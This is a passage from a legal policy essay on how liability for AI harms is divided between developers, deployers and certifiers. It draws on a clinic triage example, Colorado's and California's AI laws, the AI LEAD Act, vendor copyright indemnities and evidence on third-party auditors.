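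A duty that looks reasonable can also have this effect. For example, a rule might require a nurse to read each message before the assistant's ranking takes effect. A nurse who has read the message could rank it herself, so clinics that bought the assistant to save her time would be tempted to skip the review. Any estimate of how many would skip it is a guess, and 75 percent is a high threshold.

The clinics in breach would also value the fix, since it would save each of them $20,000 a year in expected damages. The developer would need only $1,250 more from each of these 80 clinics to make the fix worthwhile. But many of them probably believe they comply, and a clinic that expects to owe nothing has no reason to pay for a safer model.

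Lawmakers could remove the problem by making a clinic liable only for harm that its breach caused. In the example, a clinic without a nurse would pay for the mistakes she would have caught, and the developer would pay for those that only the fix could prevent. The developer would then gain $2 million from the fix no matter what share of clinics were in breach. The AI LEAD Act, now before the U.S. Senate, sets a similar limit by counting a deployer's misuse only if it is the proximate cause of the harm. Causation would be hard to prove, because a court would have to decide whether a nurse would have caught a mistake in a message she never read, and the doctors who edited AI-drafted replies missed most of the errors they did read.

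### Colorado's exclusion for chat tools

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will give legal force to the wording of acceptable use policies when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law regulates software that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Businesses that use such software must notify the people affected and, after an unfavorable decision, explain the software's role and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Developers must document the software's intended uses and known limitations.

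Colorado's AI Act excludes tools that communicate with consumers in ordinary language if they meet two conditions. The tool must not be contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy must prohibit that use. A developer can meet the second condition with one sentence, and the Act doesn't require the developer to enforce the ban. In *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to fall outside the Act and advises their developers to make clear in marketing and contracts that the systems are not intended to assist with such decisions.

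A rental agency in Denver might use a general chatbot to rank applicants for apartments, even though the developer banned this use and never advertised it. Because the agency has configured the chatbot for a consequential decision, the Act's exclusion no longer applies, and the agency must give the notices the Act requires. The developer probably owes no documentation. If a rejected applicant sued for discrimination, the agency would probably bear any liability alone. The Act divides fault between developers and deployers, but a developer isn't liable for a use that it did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for.

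That may be the right result for this agency, which ignored a plain rule. It would be less fair if the developer knew thousands of agencies were doing the same and did nothing. The Act also exempts a component supplier if someone else builds the component into a regulated system without the supplier's "actual knowledge". A developer that studies how customers use its models could therefore take on duties that a rival avoids by not checking.

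Colorado's Act still limits what a developer can gain from its policy. A ban on ranking tenants does not help a developer that advertises the chatbot for that purpose. The Act also leaves other state and federal remedies in place, including product liability, so an injured person could still argue that the product was defective.

### When courts can look past the terms

Courts can judge a product's intended use by how the developer sells it. In Colorado, a use counts as the developer's own if the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for it. Any one of these is enough, so an advertised use would still count even if the documentation disclaimed it. The US Food and Drug Administration also considers both advertising and labels when deciding what a medical device is for.

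The AI LEAD Act has a weaker version of this check, because the court infers an intended use only if the developer has not specified one. A developer that writes "not for clinical use" on a product it sells to clinics has arguably specified a use, so the court might not infer one. The patient could still argue that the developer breached an express warranty. The bill counts any material description of a product as an express warranty, so a developer that advertises help with triage on its sales page could be liable if the assistant fails to provide it.

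Marketing is less useful evidence for general-purpose models. A developer can advertise that its model understands medical text without mentioning any medical task, and it sells the same model to clinics, travel agencies and schools.

The AI LEAD Act partly fills this gap by making developers strictly liable for foreseeable misuse. If a developer can predict that most clinics will skip a required review, it can't avoid liability just because the clinics breached its terms. It therefore has less reason to add duties that clinics won't keep, and more reason to make the fix. Liability also depends on what the developer could reasonably have foreseen, so it gains nothing by not looking, unlike the component supplier in Colorado. However, the patient still has to prove that the assistant was defective.

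American courts disagree about how far a warning protects a seller from liability. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller could assume that users would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. Under the stricter Restatement (Third), a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product has to do so, and a warning that leaves a significant risk is not enough.

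The Texas Supreme Court followed the stricter view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic ignored a warning on a tire and tried to mount it on a rim half an inch too large, and the tire exploded. The court upheld the verdict for the mechanic because the manufacturer could have used a safer design. By the same reasoning, the triage developer could not avoid liability by warning clinics about short messages if it could reasonably have made the assistant ask for the patient's age.

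The AI LEAD Act contains no rule that a good warning defeats a design claim. It would also require a warning to tell an ordinary user enough about the foreseeable risks and safe use. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably not meet that requirement.

The patient may struggle to prove that a better design was available, because few patients could show that different training would have fixed how the model handles short messages without making something else worse. The best evidence might be the developer's next release, if that version asks for the patient's age. But federal courts do not normally admit a later improvement as proof that the earlier version was defective. They may admit it to show that a better design was feasible, if the developer disputes that.

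Developers might want courts to extend drug law's learned-intermediary rule to AI. Under that rule, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor knows both the drug and the patient and decides whether to prescribe. The developer of a triage assistant could argue that it needs to warn only the clinic. Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review each recommendation, and remain responsible for it, resembles a contractual version of this rule.

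The analogy to a prescribing doctor is fair if a nurse judges each message for herself and knows the assistant's weaknesses. It fails at a clinic where nobody reads the messages until morning, because there is no intermediary between the assistant and the patient. Courts have recognized a similar exception for mass vaccination, where patients may receive a vaccine without a doctor considering each case. New Jersey's highest court made another exception in 1999 for a contraceptive that its maker had advertised directly to patients. Even an attentive nurse may know less than a prescribing doctor, since the documentation may have gone only to the manager who signed the contract. An update can also change the assistant's behavior after she has learned its faults. The rule concerns warnings, so it would not by itself defeat a claim that the assistant was badly designed.

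### Why a liable developer might write good terms

A developer that pays for harm at compliant clinics benefits directly from terms that prevent harm. In the example, once it has made the fix, getting every clinic to employ a nurse saves it $1.5 million a year in damages. It has also seen test results that no clinic has. If those results show that the assistant handles children's symptoms badly, a term that excludes children gives clinics useful information and is not an evasion. A developer with no liability has less reason to investigate the problem or mention it.

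Clinics may also comply more often than the breach calculation suggests. Klyman expects companies to follow acceptable use policies even without enforcement, because they want to avoid legal risk. If only a fifth of the clinics were in breach, the fix would still be worth $1.6 million to the developer, more than three times its cost.

Competition between developers could discourage unreasonable terms. Before the fix, a clinic that can't meet the terms faces $40,000 a year in expected damages, whereas one that can meet them by hiring a nurse spends $10,000. A clinic should therefore be willing to pay up to $30,000 more for a contract it can meet. Klyman notes that risk-averse legal teams may already steer companies towards models with fewer restrictions. A hospital chain's lawyers would probably notice the difference, but a clinic with a dozen staff might not read the terms.

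Even a well-meaning developer will tend to require too many precautions, because the clinics pay for them. After the fix and the first nurse, $5,000 of expected harm remains at each clinic. A second nurse who prevented $4,000 of it would save the developer money but cost the clinic $10,000. Clinics could demand a lower fee in return if they understood the cost before they signed.

The most reliable terms are those the software enforces. Developers already do something like this when they filter training data and train models to refuse requests that would violate their policies, as Klyman describes. The triage developer could make the assistant send every mention of chest pain straight to a nurse and refuse to rank a message until it knows the patient's age. A clinic can't accidentally breach a rule that the software applies automatically, so the developer couldn't use such a breach to avoid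 liability.

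## Contracts that protect customers who follow the vendor's rules

A model sometimes reproduces copyrighted text or code, and the copyright owner may sue the business that used the model. Several vendors already promise to defend that business and pay the damages if it kept certain safeguards switched on. The vendor is the company that sells access to the model, usually its developer, though Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

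The vendor's promise is an indemnity, so unlike a statutory safe harbor, it leaves the customer liable to the copyright owner. If the owner wins a judgment and the vendor has gone bankrupt, the customer has to pay it alone.

### What Microsoft asks of its customers

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft will pay judgments and settlements as long as the customer used the required safeguards and did not deliberately try to produce infringing material, according to the company's wording in JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists those safeguards for products whose safety settings the customer can change, chiefly the Azure OpenAI Service. The list does not apply to Microsoft's ready-made Copilot assistants whose safety settings are fixed.

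Suppose the software company builds its triage assistant on Azure, and the assistant also writes short pieces of advice for patients. One day the advice repeats two paragraphs of a medical handbook, and the publisher sues. Microsoft will take the case only if the company had already done the following:

- It told the model, in the standing instructions that accompany every request, to avoid infringing copyright. Microsoft supplies sample wording.
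- It tested its own product for copied material, dealt with any significant copying that continued, and kept the report to show Microsoft.
- It switched on a filter that blocks known protected text, because the assistant writes freely.
- It switched on a second filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

The conditions vary by use. A company whose product writes code may let the filter label a match instead of blocking it, but must then comply with any license cited in the label. Products that only generate images or transcribe speech need the instructions and the test report but no particular filter.

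A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it complied, much as a defendant must prove an affirmative defense. On a plain reading, the customer also loses protection even if its lapse made no difference to the output. If the software company forgot the standing instruction, Microsoft could refuse to defend it even if the model would have copied the handbook anyway.

Still, most of these conditions are better than the ones a triage developer might write. A filter is either on or off, and leaving it on is a small burden for the customer. The testing requirement also gives customers a reason to look for problems. The standing instruction is the weakest condition, since a customer can paste it in within a minute and the model may not follow it.

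Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment does not cover trademark claims. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a customer that asks Copilot for an original logo and gets one resembling an existing brand's.

Most of the requirements on Microsoft's list took effect on 1 December 2023, a month after a similar one for GitHub, its platform for programmers. The only later date is 21 May 2024. Customers can choose to receive the model's output before it is filtered, and from that date Microsoft stopped covering text that the filter flags too late. It still covers flagged code if the customer complies with the cited license. Existing customers get six months to meet a new requirement, but conditions for a new model or feature can apply from its launch. Lawmakers who tie a safe harbor to usage terms could copy the six-month period, which is longer than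 the 30 days OpenAI's latest usage policy gave customers.

### The promises of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

By the end of 2023, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made similar promises, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. These promises generally did not cover free versions of the products.

Google's promise to protect customers has two parts, one covering claims about the data it used to train its models and the other covering claims about what the models produce. In *Shared fate*, Google's announcement, Suggs and Venables (2023) described the first part as an existing protection that customers had asked the company to spell out. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces an older wording of the second part. According to Google Cloud's published change log, Google has since changed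 its definition of a fine-tuned model, so the details for those models may differ now.

The table covers claims about output and compares that wording with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards the customer must use | Any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature | Citations, filters, instructions and similar tools | No list, but the use must comply with the terms |
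| Customer edits the output | No cover | No cover | No cover for claims that arise from the edit |
| Customer fine-tunes the model | Cover if it had the right to use its data | Cover if it had the right to use its data | No cover for claims that arise from its data or changes |
| Left out | Beta services, synthetic voices made from text prompts, trademark claims | Free use, trademark claims | Unpaid use, trademark claims, use of patented inventions |

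All three also refuse to pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing. Google's April 2026 list of covered services included only generally available versions of its models (Google Cloud, 2026).

OpenAI's exclusions are the hardest for customers to avoid. Its indemnity does not apply if the customer used the output "in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. The software company did this when it built a triage assistant on OpenAI's model, as does almost everyone who builds a product this way. Read literally, the exclusion would leave the indemnity covering very little. OpenAI's terms send disputes to an arbitrator, who might well read the exclusion more narrowly. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower and applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

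Anthropic's promise has a different weakness. It covers use "in accordance with these Terms", and the terms include the usage policy, which requires a qualified person to review triage recommendations. A clinic that skipped this review could arguably lose its protection against copyright claims, even though a nurse doing the review would not have noticed two copied paragraphs. The clinic could reply that a separate exclusion for breaches applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the breach.

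### What happens when the patient sues

None of this helps the software company when its assistant ranks a heart attack as routine and the patient sues. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that their output is accurate. The customer has to decide whether a person should review the output. Neither side can recover more than the previous 12 months' fees from the other, even for negligence or strict product liability. That limit does not apply to the indemnities, and it cannot bind the patient, who never signed the contract.

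In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI gives one real assurance, that the services will conform in all material respects to the documentation. Otherwise OpenAI, too, supplies them "as is" and caps its liability at 12 months' fees. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the version dated 1 January 2026 kept the cap. OpenAI also states that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Yet under the same document's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, doctors must verify the product's information and must not rely mainly on it when they make decisions about a patient. If a statute protected only intended uses, doctors who used that product could have to argue about which passage applies.

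The May 2025 agreement also requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against any claim related to the customer's application, and the cap does not limit this promise. If the patient sued the software company, the company could normally recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI. If the patient sued OpenAI, the software company would, as the agreement is written, owe OpenAI the whole award plus legal fees. A law that let patients sue developers more easily would therefore barely change how these two companies divide the loss unless it also dealt with their contract. The AI LEAD Act partly tries to do this, and Colorado does it by banning certain indemnities.

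Google Cloud's customers likewise have to defend Google if someone sues over their data or applications, according to the ConductAtlas summary of its terms.

### How the terms have changed since 2023

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the public terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. It concluded that these companies gave their customers no enforceable assurance of quality, reliability or accuracy (*Can we rely on information sharing?*, 2023). The institute was responding to an argument, made during the European Union's debate over its AI Act, that the law needed to regulate only the businesses at the end of the supply chain, because these would insist on safe models from their suppliers.

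All five companies supplied their products "as is", disclaimed warranties and refused to pay for most kinds of damage. Four capped their liability at the price paid or at $200 or less. Four required customers who broke the terms to indemnify them, and Anthropic required indemnity for essentially any claim connected with a customer's access, even if the customer had followed the terms.

Anthropic has since dropped that demand. A customer now indemnifies it only for claims about the customer's own data or about use that breaks certain rules. The disclaimers and caps remain, though a year's fees can be far more than $200 for a large customer. OpenAI's demand looks broader than the one the Future of Life Institute recorded, because it now includes claims about applications that break no rule. The difference may only reflect stricter terms for businesses, since the institute read OpenAI's general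 terms of use and an earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* included the same demand.

The biggest change is the copyright cover, which the institute's comparison left out. Google had announced its version two weeks before the study appeared. Anthropic's cover began on 1 January 2024, according to the announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Competition is the most likely reason that so many vendors made the same promise within a few months. It did not lead them to make similar promises about accuracy or injury, which supports the institute's view that customers, many of them small, cannot get such terms by asking.

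### Why copyright and not injury

The vendors' contracts don't give a reason for covering copyright alone, but they offer some evidence for and against the usual explanations.

Who controls a risk explains much of what vendors cover and exclude. A vendor chooses the training data and can build a filter that compares output with known texts. The exclusions mostly concern things the customer chooses, such as its own data and edits. All four vendors exclude trademarks, since whether a logo infringes one depends on how the customer uses it in trade. OpenAI's newest exclusion also fits this pattern. It concerns Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, so the customer decides whose voice to imitate. OpenAI added the feature in October 2026, by ConductAtlas's dating, and refused to indemnify anyone for it.

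However, none of these contracts covers injuries, even though a developer also controls much of what makes a model dangerous to patients. A developer could promise to pay for injuries at clinics that have a nurse review the rankings, just as Microsoft pays for copyright claims against customers that keep the filter on. The two cases may differ because Microsoft runs the filter on its own servers, whereas the developer cannot see whether a nurse read a message. Which harms vendors cover therefore seems to depend more on how easily they can check compliance than on how much they control the risk.

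Vendors' choice to cover copyright claims but not output errors probably depends more on how often losses happen than on how large each one is. Anthropic and OpenAI put no cap on their copyright indemnities, so the risk of a very large claim does not seem to deter them. Yet they would not have covered even the small award against Air Canada for bad advice. Vendors warn customers that output may be wrong, so a promise to pay for every error could bring a constant stream of small claims. Successful copyright claims against customers who keep the filters on are presumably much rarer.

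In the triage example, whether the vendor can cover the harm depends heavily on how often it occurs. The 100 clinics each pay $20,000 a year, or $2 million in total, but without the fix or the nurses the expected harm is $4 million, which no vendor could cover at that price. With the fix and effective review, expected harm falls to $0.5 million, and the vendor could cover it for an extra $5,000 per clinic. If the nurses catch only a third of the remaining harm, the extra cost is about $13,000 per clinic. A vendor that can't tell how well each clinic's nurses review would have to charge every clinic the higher price, and the careful clinics would decline.

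Insurability is a weaker explanation. Insurers dislike losses that arrive together. Copyright claims could easily do so, since every customer uses a model trained on the same data, and so could claims over a flaw in a triage model that affects 100 clinics. But clinics commonly carry malpractice insurance, so they may need a vendor's promise less than a company worried about copyright does.

Vendors also have their own reason to take over copyright cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both control the defense of any claim they cover, including the choice of lawyers. A ruling that a customer's output infringed copyright could encourage suits against the vendor, so the vendor probably prefers to run the case rather than leave it to a small customer that might settle badly. One clinic's loss in a lawsuit over a missed heart attack is less of a threat, because the next case will involve a different message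 and a different clinic.

Discrimination can originate with the vendor or the customer. A landlord's chatbot may rank applicants unfairly because of the model, the landlord's instructions or the past decisions used as examples. The vendor normally sees neither the applicants nor the outcomes, and no filter can spot an unfair ranking from one answer. The vendor could test the model for bias in advance, but it would still not know how the landlord uses the rankings.

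### Whether paying made the vendors more careful

A vendor that pays for whatever gets past its filter has a reason to improve the filter. Supporters of a deployer safe harbor hope for this effect, and copyright would be a good place to look for it. The contracts can't show whether it occurs, because they list the customer's duties and not the changes vendors made to their own models. Microsoft requires customers to use filters it built, but that doesn't establish that the promise led it to build or improve them.

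The revisions to the terms are slightly discouraging. When customers began using the feature that filters output after delivery, Microsoft left the extra risk with them, though it could have accepted that risk and tried to make the feature safer. OpenAI likewise excluded Prompt-to-Voice from its indemnity, along with anything in beta, where more of the faults are still undiscovered. Both choices are reasonable for a company that has to price its indemnity, and either company may have improved its safeguards as well. But a vendor that writes its own safe harbor can respond to a new risk by narrowing its promise, which would be harder for a developer liable under a statute.

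Better evidence would come from measuring how often successive models reproduced copyrighted text before and after vendors began offering indemnities in late 2023. Because models improve for many reasons, a fair test would compare that trend with the trend in a fault vendors don't cover, such as wrong medical advice. It would also have to separate the effect of the indemnities from that of copyright owners' suits against the vendors themselves, which give vendors a reason to prevent copying even without indemnities.

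## Certification and standards as the condition for protection

A developer that writes the terms of protection can write them to its own advantage. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by tying protection to something the developer doesn't control, such as an outside auditor's certificate or a published standard. A clinic might then be safe from lawsuits as long as its triage assistant was certified. Its patients would depend partly on the auditor, who would need funding and oversight.

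### How California's liability shield disappeared

In March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney rewrote his bill SB 813 as a plan for certifying AI. The attorney general would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been an affirmative defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

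The law firm Pillsbury described this as a "certification shield" for developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) concluded that the shield would protect every defendant, including negligent deployers and end users. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but deploys the cars anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. A clinic that ignored its receptionist's warnings about chest pain would have had the same protection. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could at least sue the developer.

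The staff also warned that a certified developer would have little reason to look for new risks, which would make safety a "check-the-box" exercise. Deployers would also have reason not to investigate, because knowing of a danger might make them look guilty of intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations were qualified.

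McNerney gave up the liability protection in stages. In April 2025 he accepted the committee's amendments, which removed the protection for deployers and, for developers, replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome the presumption. It would therefore have added little to a defendant's existing protection, as with the presumption in Maryland's HB 712.

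The bill then stalled until McNerney amended it again on 5 January 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no liability protection in the new version and doesn't explain why it was removed. The most likely reason is opposition from trial lawyers, who had attacked the protection, and from a coalition of children's and technology-accountability groups, which had asked McNerney to remove it. Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, had said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the 2026 version would change the type of legal protection on offer.

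Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring one is voluntary. The one remaining sentence on lawsuits makes an audit that followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from developing, modifying or using AI.

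This applies to the clinic as well as the developer. The clinic could show the jury a good audit, and the jury could still decide that the clinic should have had a nurse on duty at night. The sentence probably changes little, because courts could already consider compliance with industry standards, as the trial lawyers pointed out in 2025.

Without the shield, developers have less reason to volunteer for certification. TechNet, which opposed the bill throughout its time in the Senate, complained in January that the framework lacked "clear incentives". The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. For example, a hospital chain could refuse to buy an unaudited assistant. AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

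Other states have made different choices. Minnesota's HF 4544 would keep a shield, as a rebuttable presumption against liability. The presumption would apply only if a licensed organization had verified the system and the injury arose from a risk that the organization was licensed to verify, according to track.mn. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, according to Fathom, while the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) only order a study. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

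### What compliance is worth in Texas and under the AI LEAD Act

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, protects firms that follow a recognized risk framework. This protection is narrow because the Act mainly bans a short list of intentional practices, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and penalties are up to $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

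A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through certain means, including testing and complaints from others. An internal review also counts, but only if the firm substantially complies with a recognized framework, such as the latest generative AI profile from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A firm that follows the framework but never finds the violation cannot use this defense.

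The Act also requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Suppose a Texas clinic forgets to do this and its manager notices during a yearly review. The clinic has a defense if it follows NIST's profile, but if a patient's complaint had revealed the omission, it would have a defense without following any framework.

The Texas rule thus rewards firms for looking for problems, which ordinary liability can discourage. It doesn't require them to correct what they find, although the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if the firm fixes the violation in that time. The patient whose heart attack the assistant missed cannot sue under the Act, but can probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim against the clinic.

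Under the AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, the court in the patient's own lawsuit must treat a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court may take that into account but can still find a defect. Both rules apply to design and to warnings.

Suppose a regulation required triage software to ask for the patient's age. An assistant that never asked would count as defective if the patient's age was the reason for the danger, but the patient would still have to prove that the missing question caused the injury. If the assistant did ask and then ranked chest pain too low, its maker could cite its compliance with the regulation but still lose.

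This asymmetry makes sense if regulations set a minimum. Regulators rarely know as much about a model as its developer does, and they write rules before accidents reveal the gaps. If compliance were a full defense, the developer would have no legal reason to fix a danger regulators had overlooked. The rule covers only statutes and government regulations, however, so a jury would decide how much weight to give a private certificate. Few safety regulations yet apply to general-purpose AI, so the rule would rarely matter at first.

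| | What the firm must do | Who benefits | Effect on an injured person's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Use or supply a certified system | Any defendant | Defeats the claim unless misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Supply a certified system | Developer | Presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overcome |
| SB 813, as signed | Have an audit that follows an identified standard | Developer or deployer | Evidence only |
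| Texas | Discover its own violation in an approved way | Developer or deployer | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Comply with safety statutes and regulations | Developer | Evidence only, but a breach proves a defect |

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants have to submit pollution audits. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year randomized trial with 473 plants. For the treatment group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

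Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The trial changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

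SB 813 would not have prevented the old auditing problem in Gujarat, because it lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses and forbids only payment that depends on the result. An auditor who expects to be replaced after an unfavorable report has a reason to write a favorable one, even for a flat fee. SB 813's general independence requirement might help if the state agency interprets it strictly. A stronger rule would have the agency choose the auditor. The Assembly committee also quotes Anthropic's proposal for government or pooled funding, which would resemble Gujarat's central pool.

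Lenient certifiers also attract less trustworthy customers. Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that flagged dangerous sites. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. His later paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that the difference held up among complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better.

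Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a privacy seal doesn't certify everything that SiteAdvisor rated. TRUSTe (2006) replied that it turned down 12 percent of applicants on average and required every site to make changes before certifying it. Those changes may have improved the sites. Edelman's result shows that the seal was a poor guide to which websites were safe, not that it made them worse. His explanation is that a seal is most useful to sites that customers would otherwise distrust, so these sites are the most eager to apply when the checks are weak.

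A liability shield would make this problem worse. In the triage example, if no nurses review the rankings, a liable developer expects to pay $4 million a year without the fix and $2 million with it. A certificate that removed all liability would be worth twice as much to the developer that hadn't made the fix. If the certifier couldn't tell the assistant with the fix from the one without it and charged $3 million a year, only the developer of the more dangerous assistant would buy a certificate. At a price below $2 million, both developers would apply, and neither would have a legal reason to spend $500,000 on the fix.

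A certifier might be more careful if it had to pay for its own mistakes. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency, raises the question of whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the only penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its state approval. Full liability would give certifiers a strong reason to test properly, but a small one could not pay for harm at 100 clinics, and a cautious one might refuse to certify anything. Liability limited to careless auditing, backed by compulsory insurance, seems more workable.

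### What the auditor tests

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, as European law required before the implants could go on sale. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use.

A German woman whose implants had to be removed sued the certifier, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland had made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 but had not examined the company's business records or had any implants inspected. The plaintiff argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits,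 test devices or check records, although it had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. European rules have since required unannounced visits at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

PIP's certificate was accurate in a narrow sense, because the company did have a quality system on paper, but it didn't establish what was in the implants. California's new law risks the same mistake. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum safety, reliability and security requirements. The final version defines it as a check on the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. Verification organizations are supposed to be able to assess an AI system's risks, but an ordinary auditor could approve a developer's procedures without anyone using the system.

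Testing outcomes is practical for some AI risks. Suppose the unimproved assistant ranks 10 percent of vague heart attack messages as routine and the improved one ranks 5 percent as routine. With 50 test messages, an auditor would expect about five errors from the first and two or three from the second, and chance could easily hide the difference. With 1,000 messages, the auditor would expect about 100 and 50 errors, a clear difference. Writing 1,000 realistic messages costs money, but the auditor could use them to test every triage assistant on the market.

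The auditor would need to keep the test messages secret and replace them regularly so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Random rechecks served a similar purpose in Gujarat, whereas announced visits let PIP prepare. Some harms are much harder to test this way. For example, a certifier can't easily measure how often a chatbot will worsen a user's depression over several months.

A test of the assistant also does not evaluate the clinic that uses it. A certified assistant could run at a clinic where nobody reads messages until morning, and the 2025 shield would still have protected that clinic. Minnesota's limit on which risks count is an improvement, since a presumption earned for the software's rankings need not cover an injury caused by missing staff.

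### Withdrawal, renewal and outdated standards

A certificate describes a product as it was when tested, but AI models change often. After an update, a triage assistant might handle abbreviations differently while keeping its old certificate. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have required each certifier to specify which updates needed a new certificate and to withdraw approval from systems that stopped meeting its requirements. The signed law contains neither duty because it no longer creates certificates with a legal effect. It only requires the agency to develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors.

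A duty to recheck is of little use if nobody enforces it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised yearly review of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A company that earns its money from seals has little reason to withdraw them. A public count of withdrawals would show whether a certifier ever does so. Earlier versions of SB 813 required certifiers to report the overall results of their assessments every year, but the final law mainly requires summaries of their methods and any changes in their funding.

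Withdrawing a certificate also creates a problem for deployers. The 2025 shield depended on whether the system was certified when the injury occurred. If the certifier withdrew the certificate on Monday and the assistant missed a heart attack on Tuesday, the clinic might lose its protection before learning of the withdrawal. A short grace period after notice would be fair. Slow withdrawal, however, puts patients at risk. The coalition that opposed the shield objected that a developer would keep its immunity even after the certifier had begun to decertify it.

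Standards also become outdated. Suppose the developer has made the fix and the standard requires it. The developer then discovers a second improvement that costs $300,000 a year and prevents another $500,000 of harm a year. A liable developer would make the improvement, but a fully protected one can wait until the standard requires it. If that takes four years, the delay saves the developer $1.2 million and results in $2 million of harm to patients.

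Texas partly avoids the problem of outdated standards by requiring compliance with the latest version of NIST's profile, but a firm could lose its defense on the day NIST publishes a revision. Ohio's cybersecurity law handles revisions better because it gives businesses a year to adopt them. Both rules still depend on timely revisions. The AI LEAD Act would address this by treating compliance as evidence rather than a full defense, so a jury could still consider whether the developer should have gone beyond an old standard.

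### The case for a clear rule

Defenders of safe harbors make a good argument that certification would help small businesses. A clinic with a dozen staff can't examine a foundation model, and the legal duty to take "reasonable care" gives it little practical guidance. It may learn what was reasonable only after paying for a trial. A certificate would give it an answer before it bought an AI assistant. Fathom also argues, in support of SB 813, that expert bodies can update detailed standards faster than legislatures can.

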